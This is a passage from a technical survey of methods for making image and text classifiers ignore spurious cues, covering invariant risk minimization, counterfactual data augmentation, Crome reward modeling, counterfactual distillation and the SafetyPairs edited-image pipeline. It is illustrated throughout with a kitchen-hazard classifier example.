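IRM came within about 6 points of the network trained without color, although nobody had specified that color was irrelevant. It didn't become completely invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that too few examples had extreme scores to estimate how the environments differed at those scores.

Suppose, with the same numbers, that inspectors at two sites judge whether each kitchen is dangerous and get a quarter of them wrong. A colleague then puts up warning stickers, which match the inspectors' verdicts in 80% of kitchens at one site and 90% at the other. A classifier trained on these verdicts can match 85% of them by looking for stickers, but only 75% by correctly judging the danger from the burner, the handle and the child. At a third site, where stickers match the verdicts in only 10% of kitchens, looking for stickers gives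 10% accuracy, while judging the danger correctly still gives 75%.

Accuracy against the inspectors' verdicts understates the difference between the two classifiers, because a classifier that judges a kitchen correctly is marked wrong whenever the inspector made a mistake. The hazard reader's judgment matches the actual danger in every kitchen. The sticker reader's matches it in 67.5% of kitchens at the two training sites and 30% at the third.

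### How many sites IRM needs

Colored MNIST has one spurious feature and two training environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyzed the case of more features, assuming unlimited data from each environment. In their model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment. For the others, which they call environmental, the relation varies. Each feature is a random number whose average depends on the label.

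If the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM's success depends on whether there are more environments than environmental features. If there are, then barring unlikely coincidences, the best solution to the IRM problem ignores the environmental features completely. Otherwise, as long as the environments differ enough, some classifier that uses environmental features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower loss than the best invariant classifier, so IRM no longer selects the invariant one.

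An example with two sites and two cues shows why. Suppose stickers are a strong sign of danger at the first site and shiny pans are a weak one, with average readings of 2 and 1 in dangerous kitchens and −2 and −1 in safe ones. At the second site, the strengths are swapped. Neither cue is stable, but their sum averages 3 in dangerous kitchens and −3 in safe ones at both sites. A classifier that uses this sum alongside the real hazard satisfies IRM's constraint and predicts the labels better than one that uses the hazard alone. A third site, where the sum has a different average, is needed to expose the classifier's reliance on these cues.

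Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a similar theorem for linear predictors, but the number of environments it requires grows with the size of the input. They called this pessimistic because two environments had often been enough in their experiments. Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition is milder but still hard to meet with photographs. Many details in a kitchen photograph depend on the site, such as the tiles, camera angle and stove brand, and few organizations could collect data from more sites than there are such details.

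For nonlinear networks, more sites may not help unless they cover nearly all the inputs the classifier will receive. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved this by constructing a classifier that uses only invariant features on inputs that resemble the training data, but also uses the environmental features on all other inputs, as ERM would. With 1,000 environmental features and one choice of the constants in their theorem, it differs from the best invariant classifier on fewer than one training example in a trillion. Its penalty is tiny, so it looks nearly optimal. But in an environment far enough from the training ones, it gives the same answers as ERM on almost every input, and it can be wrong more than 97% of the time if the correlations there are reversed and strong enough.

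A kitchen classifier of this kind would judge by the burner, the handle and the child in kitchens like those it trained on, and by stickers in kitchens that looked different. The theorem proves that such classifiers exist and that IRM doesn't noticeably penalize them, but not that training a network would produce one. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that the theorem also relies on environments that barely overlap.

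### Where IRMv1 increases reliance on the spurious feature

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that can occur with few features and without distant environments. They reduced Colored MNIST to two yes/no features, the digit class and the color, and changed the error rates. In the kitchen example, the visible hazard now matches the label in 90% of scenes at every site, while stickers match the label in 80% of scenes at one training site and 75% at the other. At a new site, stickers match the label in only 10% of scenes. The table gives the squared losses and the scores for kitchens with a visible hazard, from −1 ("safe") to +1 ("unsafe").

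| | ERM | Original IRM | IRMv1 with a very large λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a visible hazard and a sticker | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Score with a visible hazard and no sticker | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Loss at first training site | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss at second training site | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Loss at new site | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The original IRM objective correctly ignores the sticker. IRMv1 relies on the sticker even more than ERM does, and increasing λ makes this worse.

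The reason is that the penalty checks confidence only on average. Let a be the score when there is a hazard and a sticker, b the score when there is a hazard but no sticker, and β the share of scenes where the sticker disagrees with the label. Scores for scenes without a hazard are the mirror image. The penalty at a site is zero if

*a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1) = a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β).*

Scores that ignore the sticker (a = b = 0.8) satisfy this equation for every β, but so do the IRMv1 scores in the table. The IRMv1 scores are too high when the two cues agree and too low when they conflict, and these errors cancel out at each training site. Both sides of the equation are linear in β, so any pair of scores that satisfies it at two sites satisfies it at all sites, including the new one. Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 would still produce these scores no matter how many training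 sites they added, as long as stickers disagreed with the labels in less than 28% of scenes at each site.

All three classifiers flag the same kitchens if the threshold is zero, so accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. The problem matters when a monitor uses a higher threshold. A robot that stops at scores above 0.4 would stop for a hazard without a sticker if it used the ERM classifier, but not if it used the IRMv1 classifier.

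Real networks behaved less badly than the theory predicts. In this setting, the networks Kamath and colleagues trained with IRMv1 had about the same test loss as those trained with ERM. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 clearly did better than ERM, although the network with the best value of the training objective did worse on the test data than always giving a score of zero.

They also showed that small sampling errors can make a strict version of the constraint fail. They took a setting with three environments where the strict version worked and shifted the error rates by at most half a percentage point, about the error to expect from a sample of 10,000 photographs per site. After the shift, no useful classifier satisfied the constraint exactly, and the method gave every input a score of zero. A moderate λ allows small violations, but there was no principled way to choose it. Even the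 original IRM objective can fail when several classifiers are invariant, because the one with the lowest loss at the training sites may have a higher loss than another elsewhere.

### Comparison with well-tuned ordinary training

The choice of settings such as λ explained much of IRM's apparent advantage. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight alternatives, including IRM, which both researchers had helped invent. They trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets, each divided into several environments, and held out one environment at a time for testing.

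They chose settings in three ways: by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, on each training environment left out in turn, and on the test environment itself. A real designer can't use the third method, because it requires labeled data from the place where the classifier will be used.

| Basis for choosing settings | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
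|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Left-out training environment | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. On Colored MNIST, IRM had a large advantage only when its settings were chosen using the test environment. According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues had also chosen IRM's settings by test accuracy in their experiment. With a different coloring scheme, *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) found that IRM did no better than ERM, although a network given the digits without color did well.

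Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit ERM's good results to larger networks, careful tuning and data augmentation (random crops, flips and color changes to the training images). But their comparison doesn't closely match the sticker problem. Except in Colored MNIST, their environments differ mostly in the style or setting of the images, such as photographs and cartoons of the same objects, and no cue predicts one label in training and the opposite label in testing. The results are good evidence that IRM isn't a general remedy for unfamiliar images, but weaker evidence about spurious correlations that reverse.

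### Labels without noise

The kitchen's hazard equation has no randomness, so careful annotators who follow one policy would label nearly every scene correctly. Colored MNIST's labels, by contrast, contain many errors. Without those errors, reading the digit would be 100% accurate, and ERM would have good reason to prefer it to color. In a dialogue between two students at the end of their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues conclude that ERM is a sensible way to look for a classifier with zero error everywhere when one exists, although it would need data from many environments. They add that labels from human annotators are often close to this case.

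With data from only a few environments, ERM can also reach zero training error in a worse way. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) gives the example of a network trained to tell cows from camels. It classifies green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, and memorizes the few training images that break the rule. A kitchen classifier could similarly learn that stickers mean danger and memorize the exceptions.

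IRM doesn't prevent this. A classifier with zero loss at every training site can't be improved at any of them, so it satisfies IRM's constraint no matter which features it uses. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proves a related result, that IRMv1's penalty can stay small in training but be large in testing when the training environments are very similar and spurious features allow a low loss. Today's VLMs are big enough to memorize many exceptions, so this is probably a bigger problem for them than for the small networks in the early experiments.

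*DeconDTN-Toolkit* describes one proposed remedy, an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the representation may carry. It is meant for cases where the invariant features fully determine the label, as they do in the kitchen. A classifier that uses the sticker and memorized exceptions carries more information than one that uses three variables, so the limit favors the second. But a limit that is too tight could also remove one of the three variables.

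### Repairs and successors

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, traced IRMv1's failure to its separate condition for each environment. In each environment, the average of score times label must equal a second quantity that also depends on the environment, so the averages can differ between environments. Their alternative, MRI, requires the average score among examples with a given label to be the same in every environment. Their practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that the average of score times label be the same.

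In the example from Kamath and colleagues, that average is the left side of the equation above, a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1). It is the same at two sites with different β only if a = b, so the classifier has to ignore the sticker.

MRI-v1 also did well on images. In one task, the label depended on the shape of a wave pattern, and the pattern's texture was a spurious cue. MRI-v1 reached 85–86% test accuracy, compared with 50% for ERM and 86% for a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. IRMv1 reached 52% with the usual penalty and 77% with a better optimization method. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 reached 66% with the better method, about the same as MRI-v1's 65%. So IRMv1's poor record was partly due to how people had optimized it. With the usual penalty, it often gave every image a score near zero, which is stable across environments but useless for telling the classes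 apart.

MRI is an averaged form of the conditional requirement f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, with the site as Z. It assumes that the share of each label and the distribution of the invariant features are the same in all environments. The first assumption fails if half the kitchen photographs from a staged set are labelled dangerous but almost none from family homes are. A designer could balance the shares by discarding photographs, but would lose most of the data from the homes. MRI-v1's guarantee also requires more environments than spurious features. Huh and Baidya saw no significant improvement over ERM on two image collections whose environments barely overlap.

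Risk extrapolation (REx), another successor, penalizes differences in loss between sites. *RMBRec* (2026), which compares three variants of IRM in a recommendation system, calls REx more stable and practical. But a hazard classifier will have a higher loss at a site with a blurry camera, for reasons unrelated to stickers, and training can reduce the penalty by making the classifier worse at the other sites. Rosenfeld and colleagues also extended their negative results to REx and similar methods.

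The most favorable recent evidence comes from Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They compared IRMv1 with ERM on three text datasets and created a spurious correlation in each by three methods: letting the label determine a cue, confounding, and selection. The strength of the correlation differed between the two training environments. In the first method, for example, an inserted word matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. When they reversed the correlation in testing, IRMv1 beat ERM by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points across all nine combinations of dataset and method. On data like the training data, IRMv1 was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ERM.

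The experiments suited IRM because each had one deliberate spurious correlation, two environments in which its strength differed, and equal shares of each label. Grunenwald and colleagues also trained only a single linear layer on top of a fixed language model, which makes memorizing exceptions harder. In further experiments with actors' names, which carry some real meaning, they found that the penalty needed careful adjustment. Toys on a kitchen floor could cause the same difficulty because they suggest that a child is nearby.

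Their review of earlier work on text fits this pattern. IRM had little or no advantage when researchers used natural divisions of the data, such as genres of writing, and did better when they built environments to differ in a known bias. This considerably weakens the original hope. Nobody has to mark the stickers in each photograph, but someone has to suspect the stickers, or be lucky, to collect photographs from sites where the correlation between stickers and danger differs. Lopez-Paz, who still defends invariance as a better guide to truth than probability, cites the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's related point that identifying the relevant features of a problem amounts to specifying the changes that leave it essentially the same. A designer who chooses environments also chooses, perhaps without realizing it, what the classifier will learn to ignore.

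Published uses of IRM on safety classifiers are hard to find. The closest work concerns reward models. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) aims for a reward that does not depend on features such as an answer's length or style. It separates the representation into a part that should determine the reward and a part that shouldn't, rather than finding the spurious features by comparing sites.

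### Rare hazards and features that never vary

IRM can reject a feature only if its relation to the label changes between training sites. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that a spurious feature can look invariant if the environments don't vary it. For hazards, this may be unavoidable, because no responsible site would put a real child next to a boiling pan for a photograph. If every site stages its dangerous scenes with a doll, and real children appear only in safe scenes, then "doll" predicts danger perfectly everywhere. It satisfies IRM's constraint as well as the true hazard does, and may be easier for a network to detect. The resulting classifier could pass every test at the training sites and still miss a real child in danger in a home.

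The older method of Peters and colleagues would fail more safely here. The doll and the true causes would each pass its test, but it returns only variables that appear in every passing subset, so it would return neither. IRM has to produce a classifier, and nothing in its objective favors leaving out a cue that improves prediction at every site.

The opposite problem arises if the sites follow different policies. IRM relies on the hazard having the same relation to the label at every site. Suppose one site's annotators call a scene unsafe when a child is within three feet of the stove, and another site's do so only when the child is within one foot. A child two feet away is "unsafe" at the first site and "safe" at the second, so IRM treats the child's distance as an unstable feature. A strong penalty would push the classifier to ignore distances that matter. Before using IRM, a designer should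 relabel all the scenes under one policy.

Even when a spurious correlation varies between environments, the variation is hard to detect if hazards are rare. If one photograph in 1,000 shows a dangerous kitchen and each of two sites supplies 10,000 photographs, each site has about 10 dangerous scenes. If stickers appear in 80% of them at one site and 90% at the other, the expected counts are 8 and 9, a difference that could easily be chance. Detecting it reliably with a standard statistical test would take about 200 dangerous scenes, and therefore about 200,000 photographs, from each site. The many safe photographs show only how often safe kitchens have stickers. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns more generally that estimates from small groups are noisy and that training can overfit to them.

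Staging more dangerous scenes would solve the shortage, but staged scenes are where dolls and warning stickers are most likely to appear alongside danger at every site. Editing photographs can avoid this problem, because an editor can change the doll or the sticker in a single scene without changing the danger.

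## Counterfactual data augmentation: teaching the distinction with edited examples

In counterfactual data augmentation, someone edits one feature of a training example, gives the edited copy its correct label, and trains the classifier on both versions. Suppose a photograph shows a child reaching for a boiling pan under a warning sticker. Erasing the child changes the label from "unsafe" to "safe", but erasing the sticker instead leaves it "unsafe".

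Erasing the child produces a label-flipping pair, which shows that the child matters in that scene, while erasing the sticker produces a label-preserving pair, which shows that the sticker doesn't. The two kinds of pair are therefore examples from the designer's lists of changes a classifier should respond to and changes it should ignore.

Both kinds can break a spurious correlation. Take the earlier example of 1,000 scenes, half of them unsafe, with stickers in 80% of the unsafe scenes and 20% of the safe ones. An editor could copy every scene, adding a sticker if there is none and removing it if there is one, and keep the labels. Each of the four combinations of label and sticker would then have 500 scenes, so stickers would no longer predict danger. The editor could also leave the stickers alone and reverse the danger in every copy. The 400 unsafe scenes with stickers would then gain 400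 safe copies with stickers, and each combination would again have 500 scenes.

An editor who changes the stickers must suspect that stickers are a problem, but one who reverses the danger only has to know what makes a kitchen dangerous. Reversing the danger breaks the label's correlation with every feature the editor leaves unchanged, including ones nobody has thought of. This is the main attraction of label-flipping edits, but it becomes a weakness when the editor leaves a real cause of danger unchanged, because the edits break the label's correlation with that cause too.

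### Edited film reviews

Researchers had already swapped gendered words in text to reduce gender bias. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to edit film reviews so that the sentiment label flipped, while keeping each review coherent and changing nothing unnecessarily. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes" into "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and earned 65 cents for it. The final dataset had 2,440 reviews, each with one revised version.

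The table gives accuracy for BERT and for a simple linear classifier that uses word frequencies.

| Training data | Linear, original reviews | Linear, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

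The linear classifier trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on the revised ones. It had learned to associate "romantic" with praise and "horror" with criticism. The workers didn't change such words, so in the combined data these words appeared about equally often with both labels and no longer helped predict the label. BERT relied on them less to begin with. Training on both versions lowered accuracy on original reviews a little, compared with training on the same number of originals.

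High accuracy on revised reviews could just mean that a classifier has learned the workers' editing habits, so Kaushik and colleagues also tested on unedited text from other sources. BERT trained on the combined data scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% on Twitter posts and 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Trained on the same number of reviews, all original, it scored 80.0%, 79.3% and 85.3%. These gains are better evidence for the method than accuracy on revised reviews.

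### Contrast sets

Edited examples can also serve as a test. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that dataset builders edit their test examples in small ways that usually change the correct label. An example and its edited versions form a contrast set. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every example in the set right.

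A contrast set for the kitchen might contain one dangerous scene and three safe copies: one without the child, one with the burner off and one with the handle turned in. A classifier that calls every kitchen with a child unsafe gets the dangerous scene and the copy without the child right, but fails on the other two. Ordinary test data might not reveal these errors if few of its photographs show children near cold stoves.

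Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets. In one, the model must decide whether a sentence is true of two photographs, and the researchers changed a word or replaced a photograph with a similar one from the web. A leading model's accuracy fell from 76.4% on the original test to 61.1% on the edited examples, and it answered every example correctly in only 30.1% of the sets. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, while people scored about 94% on both versions, so the edited reviews weren't harder for people to judge. Later datasets such as SafetyPairs use edited images that differ only in the hazard.

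They recommend having experts write the edits without checking a model's answers, because otherwise the set would reflect that model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes. A contrast set can reveal a model's errors near an example but can't prove there are none, since nobody can write every possible edit. They also advise against training a model on similar sets, because it might learn the pattern of the edits.

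### Why edited training data can fail

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested a second dataset that Kaushik and colleagues had collected. It was for natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 1,700 original examples and 6,600 edited versions of them. On sentences from other kinds of writing, the model did no better than when it was trained on 8,300 unedited examples.

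The edited data worked better than the 1,700 originals alone. But the edited copies repeated much of the original wording, and the augmented set had only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary set of the same size. If editing an example takes as long as writing a new one, Huang and colleagues see no clear reason to pay for edits as training data.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation, which they first work out for a linear classifier. Write the label y as +1 or −1, and suppose that a feature x averages μ when y = 1 and −μ when y = −1. The product of label and feature then averages μ over the original data. If an edit flips the label but leaves x alone, the product for the copy averages −μ, so over the pair it averages

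*½(μ − μ) = 0.*

If an edit flips the label but leaves a feature unchanged, that feature has no correlation with the label across the edited pairs. This is the desired result for a sticker, but it also happens to any real cause that the editor didn't change. A linear classifier trained on the pairs gives both a weight of zero.

Joshi and He prove that editing only some of the causal features can be worse than editing none. In their example, where the causal and spurious features are equally informative overall, they say edits must cover about 77% of the causal signal to break even, although solving their equations appears to give 50%. By either figure, editing only one of three equally informative causal features does more harm than good.

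Suppose an archive has 100 dangerous kitchens and 100 safe ones. The burner is lit in 50 of the safe kitchens, and a child stands by a cold stove in 10 others. An editor makes a safe copy of each dangerous kitchen by erasing the child and leaving the burner lit. The table shows how often two crude rules are wrong before and after the copies are added.

| Rule | Original 200 scenes | With 100 copies, all without the child | With 100 copies, split among the three causes |
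|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe if a child is within reach | 5% | 3% | 25% |
| Unsafe if the burner is lit | 25% | 50% | 39% |

When the editor erases only children, the burner alone becomes useless as a cue, and a child's presence looks almost sufficient for danger. Only the 10 photographs of children near cold stoves show that the burner matters. A classifier that learned the child rule would raise false alarms in 12 of the 32 possible kitchens, and turning off the burner would never change its output. In the last column, the editor makes the same number of copies but erases the child in a third of them, turns off the burner in another third and turns in the handle in the rest. The child rule is then wrong in a quarter of the scenes, so training should steer the classifier away from it.

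Training on too narrow a set of edits can cause missed hazards as well as false alarms. Suppose the classifier must also catch a towel touching a lit burner when nobody is nearby. If all its edited pairs involve children, it may learn too little about towels and miss the fire.

Joshi and He found the same pattern in real edits. They sorted the inference edits into types, such as inserting words, replacing words and adding a negation, and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. After training on insertions, it got 79.3% of new insertions right, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples. But it did worse than that model on word replacements (67.8% compared with 75.2%) and negations (55.0% compared with 69.3%). Training on more types of edits, without adding examples, raised accuracy on other kinds of writing.

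Edits can also create or strengthen spurious features. Workers often produced a contradiction by adding "not", which made negation an even stronger sign of contradiction. On test sentences that contained a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 49.6% after training on the edited data and 57.5% after training on ordinary data. In photographs, an editor who always erased children in the same way might leave a smudge that the classifier learned to treat as a sign of safety. Kaushik and colleagues had checked for traces of editing and found that BERT could distinguish original reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time.

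The film reviews may have done better because a long review has many opinions to change. When two workers revised the same review, only about a quarter of the positions they changed were the same, so the edits varied even though nobody planned it. A short sentence often needs only one word changed. Kitchen scenes are more like short sentences, because removing any one of three conditions makes the scene safe, and editors will tend to choose the easiest one to remove.

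Joshi and He also found that edited data barely improved BERT on other kinds of writing and made RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, worse. Both models are old and small by current standards, so we can't tell from these results how much a large VLM would gain. But the results suggest that edits help more when they cover cases the model hasn't already learned from ordinary data.

### Crome: edits by a language model

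Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, have a language model do the editing. Their method, Crome, trains reward models. Their causal graph divides an answer's features into causal attributes, such as accuracy and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. Given the question, only the causal attributes determine how good the answer is. Crome has five steps:

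1. A language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) names the causal attributes.
2. It rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one attribute, changing as little else as possible. The training data rank the upgraded answer above the original, or the original above the degraded one.
3. The researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now any use, so they label the pair a tie.
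4. They keep only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks wrongly or is unsure about.
5. They train the reward model on the original preferences and both kinds of new pair. The loss on a ranked pair falls as the better answer's score rises above the other's, and the loss on a tie is lowest when the scores are equal.

Because of step 3, nobody has to list the spurious features. Suppose the language model improves an explanation of why the sky is blue, and the clearer version is also longer. From that ranked pair alone, the reward model could learn to prefer long answers. But when the same two answers are paired with a question about baking bread, neither helps, so they are labeled a tie even though one is longer. The tie trains the reward model to give no credit for length or any other irrelevant difference between the two answers, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

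A designer could do something similar with kitchens by editing two different photographs so that the burner is off. If the pan was the only hazard, both scenes are now safe, even if they differ in stickers, paint or the presence of children. Training on the pair would teach the classifier to ignore the sticker, and to ignore the child when the stove is cold.

Crome needs a correct list of causal attributes rather than a list of spurious ones. If the language model leaves out a causal attribute, no rewrite targets it, and Joshi and He's problem could return, although the original preferences still provide some evidence about that attribute. The rewrites must also change the intended attribute without altering other causes, and Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites are imperfect. In an idealized model, they prove that the number of edited examples needed grows only with the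 logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes that edits are perfect and that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. The longer explanation of the sky would violate the second assumption.

Labeling these pairs as ties also assumes that no answer to the wrong question is better than another. This is doubtful for safety, because instructions for making a poison are still dangerous as a reply to a question about bread. Labeling them as tied with a harmless answer teaches the reward model that they are no worse.

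Crome improved safety scores on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. A Crome model based on Gemma-2-9B was right in 87.1% of safety comparisons, compared with 77.5% for an ordinary reward model and 74.7% for RRM, an earlier method that also compares answers across questions. Averaged over all categories, Crome scored 87.8%, the ordinary model 81.2% and RRM 82.5%. In another test, reward models chose the best of several sampled answers. The answers Crome chose complied with harmful requests less often than those the other two chose and refused harmless requests about as often, so the gain didn't come from refusing everything.

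The evidence on irrelevant changes is more mixed. The reWordBench test applies 23 kinds of change that keep the meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome was the most accurate on 21 of them. But its accuracy fell 19.8% from the unaltered test, only slightly less than RRM's 21.5%. Crome's advantage on altered text therefore comes mostly from its higher accuracy overall.

Both kinds of pair contributed. Crome did worse without ties than with any of the kinds of tie the researchers tried. Ties made with unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. The best results on reWordBench came from ties in which the language model rewrote the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse answer's style. A weaker language model, Gemma-3-27B, also worked as the editor, with a safety score of 83.5%.

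### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Crome's editor works from a list of causes. In counterfactual knowledge distillation, a program instead edits images until the classifier's verdict changes, and a teacher then decides whether the edit touched the real cause. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use it to correct classifiers that depend on spurious features. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.)

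Suppose a kitchen classifier changes its verdict from "unsafe" to "safe" when the program removes the sticker from a picture. The teacher compares the two pictures, sees that the child can still reach the boiling pan, and rejects the new verdict. The edited picture goes into the training data with the original picture's label, "unsafe". If the program had removed the child, the teacher would have accepted the new verdict. After checking many edits, the researchers retrain the classifier and repeat the process.

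The corrections are label-preserving pairs, but nobody has to guess which irrelevant features to edit, because the program looks for changes that affect this classifier. The table gives results for five tasks. Accuracy is the average over the four combinations of class and spurious feature, so rare combinations count as much as common ones.

| Task | Spurious feature | Before | Best rival method | After distillation |
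|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling or not | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond or not | Sex | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumor in a tissue image | Hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Distillation didn't need a record of the spurious feature in every image, which most of the rival methods had. It also worked on the square and smiling tasks when the spurious feature matched the label in every training image. Invariant risk minimization can't help in that situation, which a designer would face if every staged kitchen hazard used a doll. If the program replaced the doll with a real child, the teacher would see that the scene was still dangerous.

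In most of these experiments, the teacher was another classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation. Anyone with such data could use that classifier directly, so the results show how well the method transfers knowledge but not where to get it. In a smaller test on the square task, a human teacher also produced a clear improvement. When the teacher answered at random, the classifier did no better than guessing, so the benefit came from the teacher's judgments and not just from the extra images.

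The results also depend on the editing program. With one older program, distillation produced no improvement on the squares or the tumors. The better program, from 2025, took around 50 seconds per image on the square task, and a person might have to check thousands of pairs. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. They edit a large pretrained model's internal representation of the image along one direction at a time, such as hair color, and then turn the result back into a picture. This method produced about 48 edited images per second on the square task. It removed 77% of the classifier's remaining error on the squares, compared with 91% for the 2025 program, but did better on hair color, with 36% compared with 23%.

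Since each edit follows a known direction, the teacher can judge the whole direction at once from a collage of before-and-after pictures. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) had proposed this idea in an earlier version of the work. With 10 directions, 5 classifiers and 100 edited images per direction, the teacher makes 10 decisions instead of 5,000. This did not hurt results on the squares. On hair color, the share of error removed fell from 33% to 21%, because some directions mixed hair color with other features.

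The 2026 method also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. A classifier that distinguished freight cars from passenger cars relied partly on a view down the rails. Some edits left an empty track, which the classifier labeled a freight car. Retraining raised average accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. The discovery is more impressive than the accuracy gain, since the original classifier had misclassified only two of the 45 test cars shown with tracks.

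### Who decides what causes the hazard

Every method in this section needs someone or something to decide which edits change the correct label. Kaushik and colleagues relied on workers' ordinary understanding of English. Each worker revised one review at a time, so nobody had to write down what makes a review positive. For hazards, ordinary understanding may not be enough. Most people can make a kitchen safe, but making a laboratory shelf safe requires knowing which chemicals react. Two editors following different policies may also label the same edit differently.

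In *CoBA*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025) try to learn from classifiers which words cause the label. They train several classifiers on the same data and find the words most important for each one's predictions. They treat words that are important for most of the classifiers as causes of the label, and those important for only a few as spurious. A language model then rewrites the text to change the label while keeping the spurious words. It is allowed to alter the sentence structure and drop minor details, which makes the rewrites more varied than minimal edits. In most of their comparisons, this gave higher accuracy than other ways of augmenting text.

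But a vote can't expose a mistake that all the classifiers make. If they all learn from the fire-safety center's photographs, most will probably rely on the sticker, and it will be voted a cause of danger. The rewriting step would then change the sticker along with the label and strengthen the correlation. Jin and colleagues let an engineer add known spurious words by hand, which again requires outside knowledge.

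Crome's language model and the teacher in distillation both bring in outside knowledge. Crome needs the causes in advance, while a teacher only has to recognize them in a pair of pictures, which is easier and catches causes that nobody thought to list. But the teacher sees only the edits the program makes. If the classifier ignores the burner, an edit that turns the burner off won't change its verdict, so the program would not normally show that edit to the teacher. Distillation is therefore better at finding features the classifier should ignore than hazards it has not learned.

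Hazards also make it hard to judge a whole direction at once. Whether "child near the stove" matters depends on the burner and the handle, so no single verdict is right for every kitchen. The teacher would have to judge each picture individually, or judge the direction separately for each combination of burner and handle.

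## Producing image pairs that differ only in the hazard

Photographs that differ only in a hazard are hard to find, so researchers who want many such pairs have to make them. Editing a photograph can change more than the hazard, whereas editing a sentence leaves its other words as they were. For example, a program that erases a child from a photograph of a kitchen must fill in the cupboard behind the child, and it may also alter the tiles. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes a largely automatic way to make these pairs.

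### From an unsafe photograph to a pair

The pipeline has six steps:

1. The researchers take an unsafe image from LlavaGuard, an earlier dataset that also supplies the policy the image breaks and a written reason why.
2. A VLM captions the image. It also receives the policy, which encourages it to mention anything the policy covers.
3. GPT-4o uses the caption, reason and policy to write an edit instruction of under 15 words. The instruction should make the smallest change that brings the image within the policy, without altering the viewpoint or composition.
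4. FLUX.1 Kontext, an image editor that follows written instructions, produces four candidate images.
5. GPT-4o answers about five yes/no questions on each candidate, and one wrong answer is enough to reject it. If all four fail, the pipeline tries again with a new instruction, up to three times in all.
6. The researchers inspect the candidates that remain.

In one example from the prompt for step 3, a child in a classroom holds a lit cigarette, and the instruction replaces the cigarette with a pencil. The edited image passes if the child is holding a pencil and not a cigarette.

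Some questions concern "dynamic" facts, which the edit should change, and others concern "static" facts, which it should not. In one case, the check rejected an image because the editor had needlessly altered a flag. The static facts form a small invariance specification, a list of what must be the same in the safe and unsafe versions of the scene. GPT-4o writes a new list for each edit, so the list can require the child to stay when the edit turns off the burner, but not when the edit removes the child.

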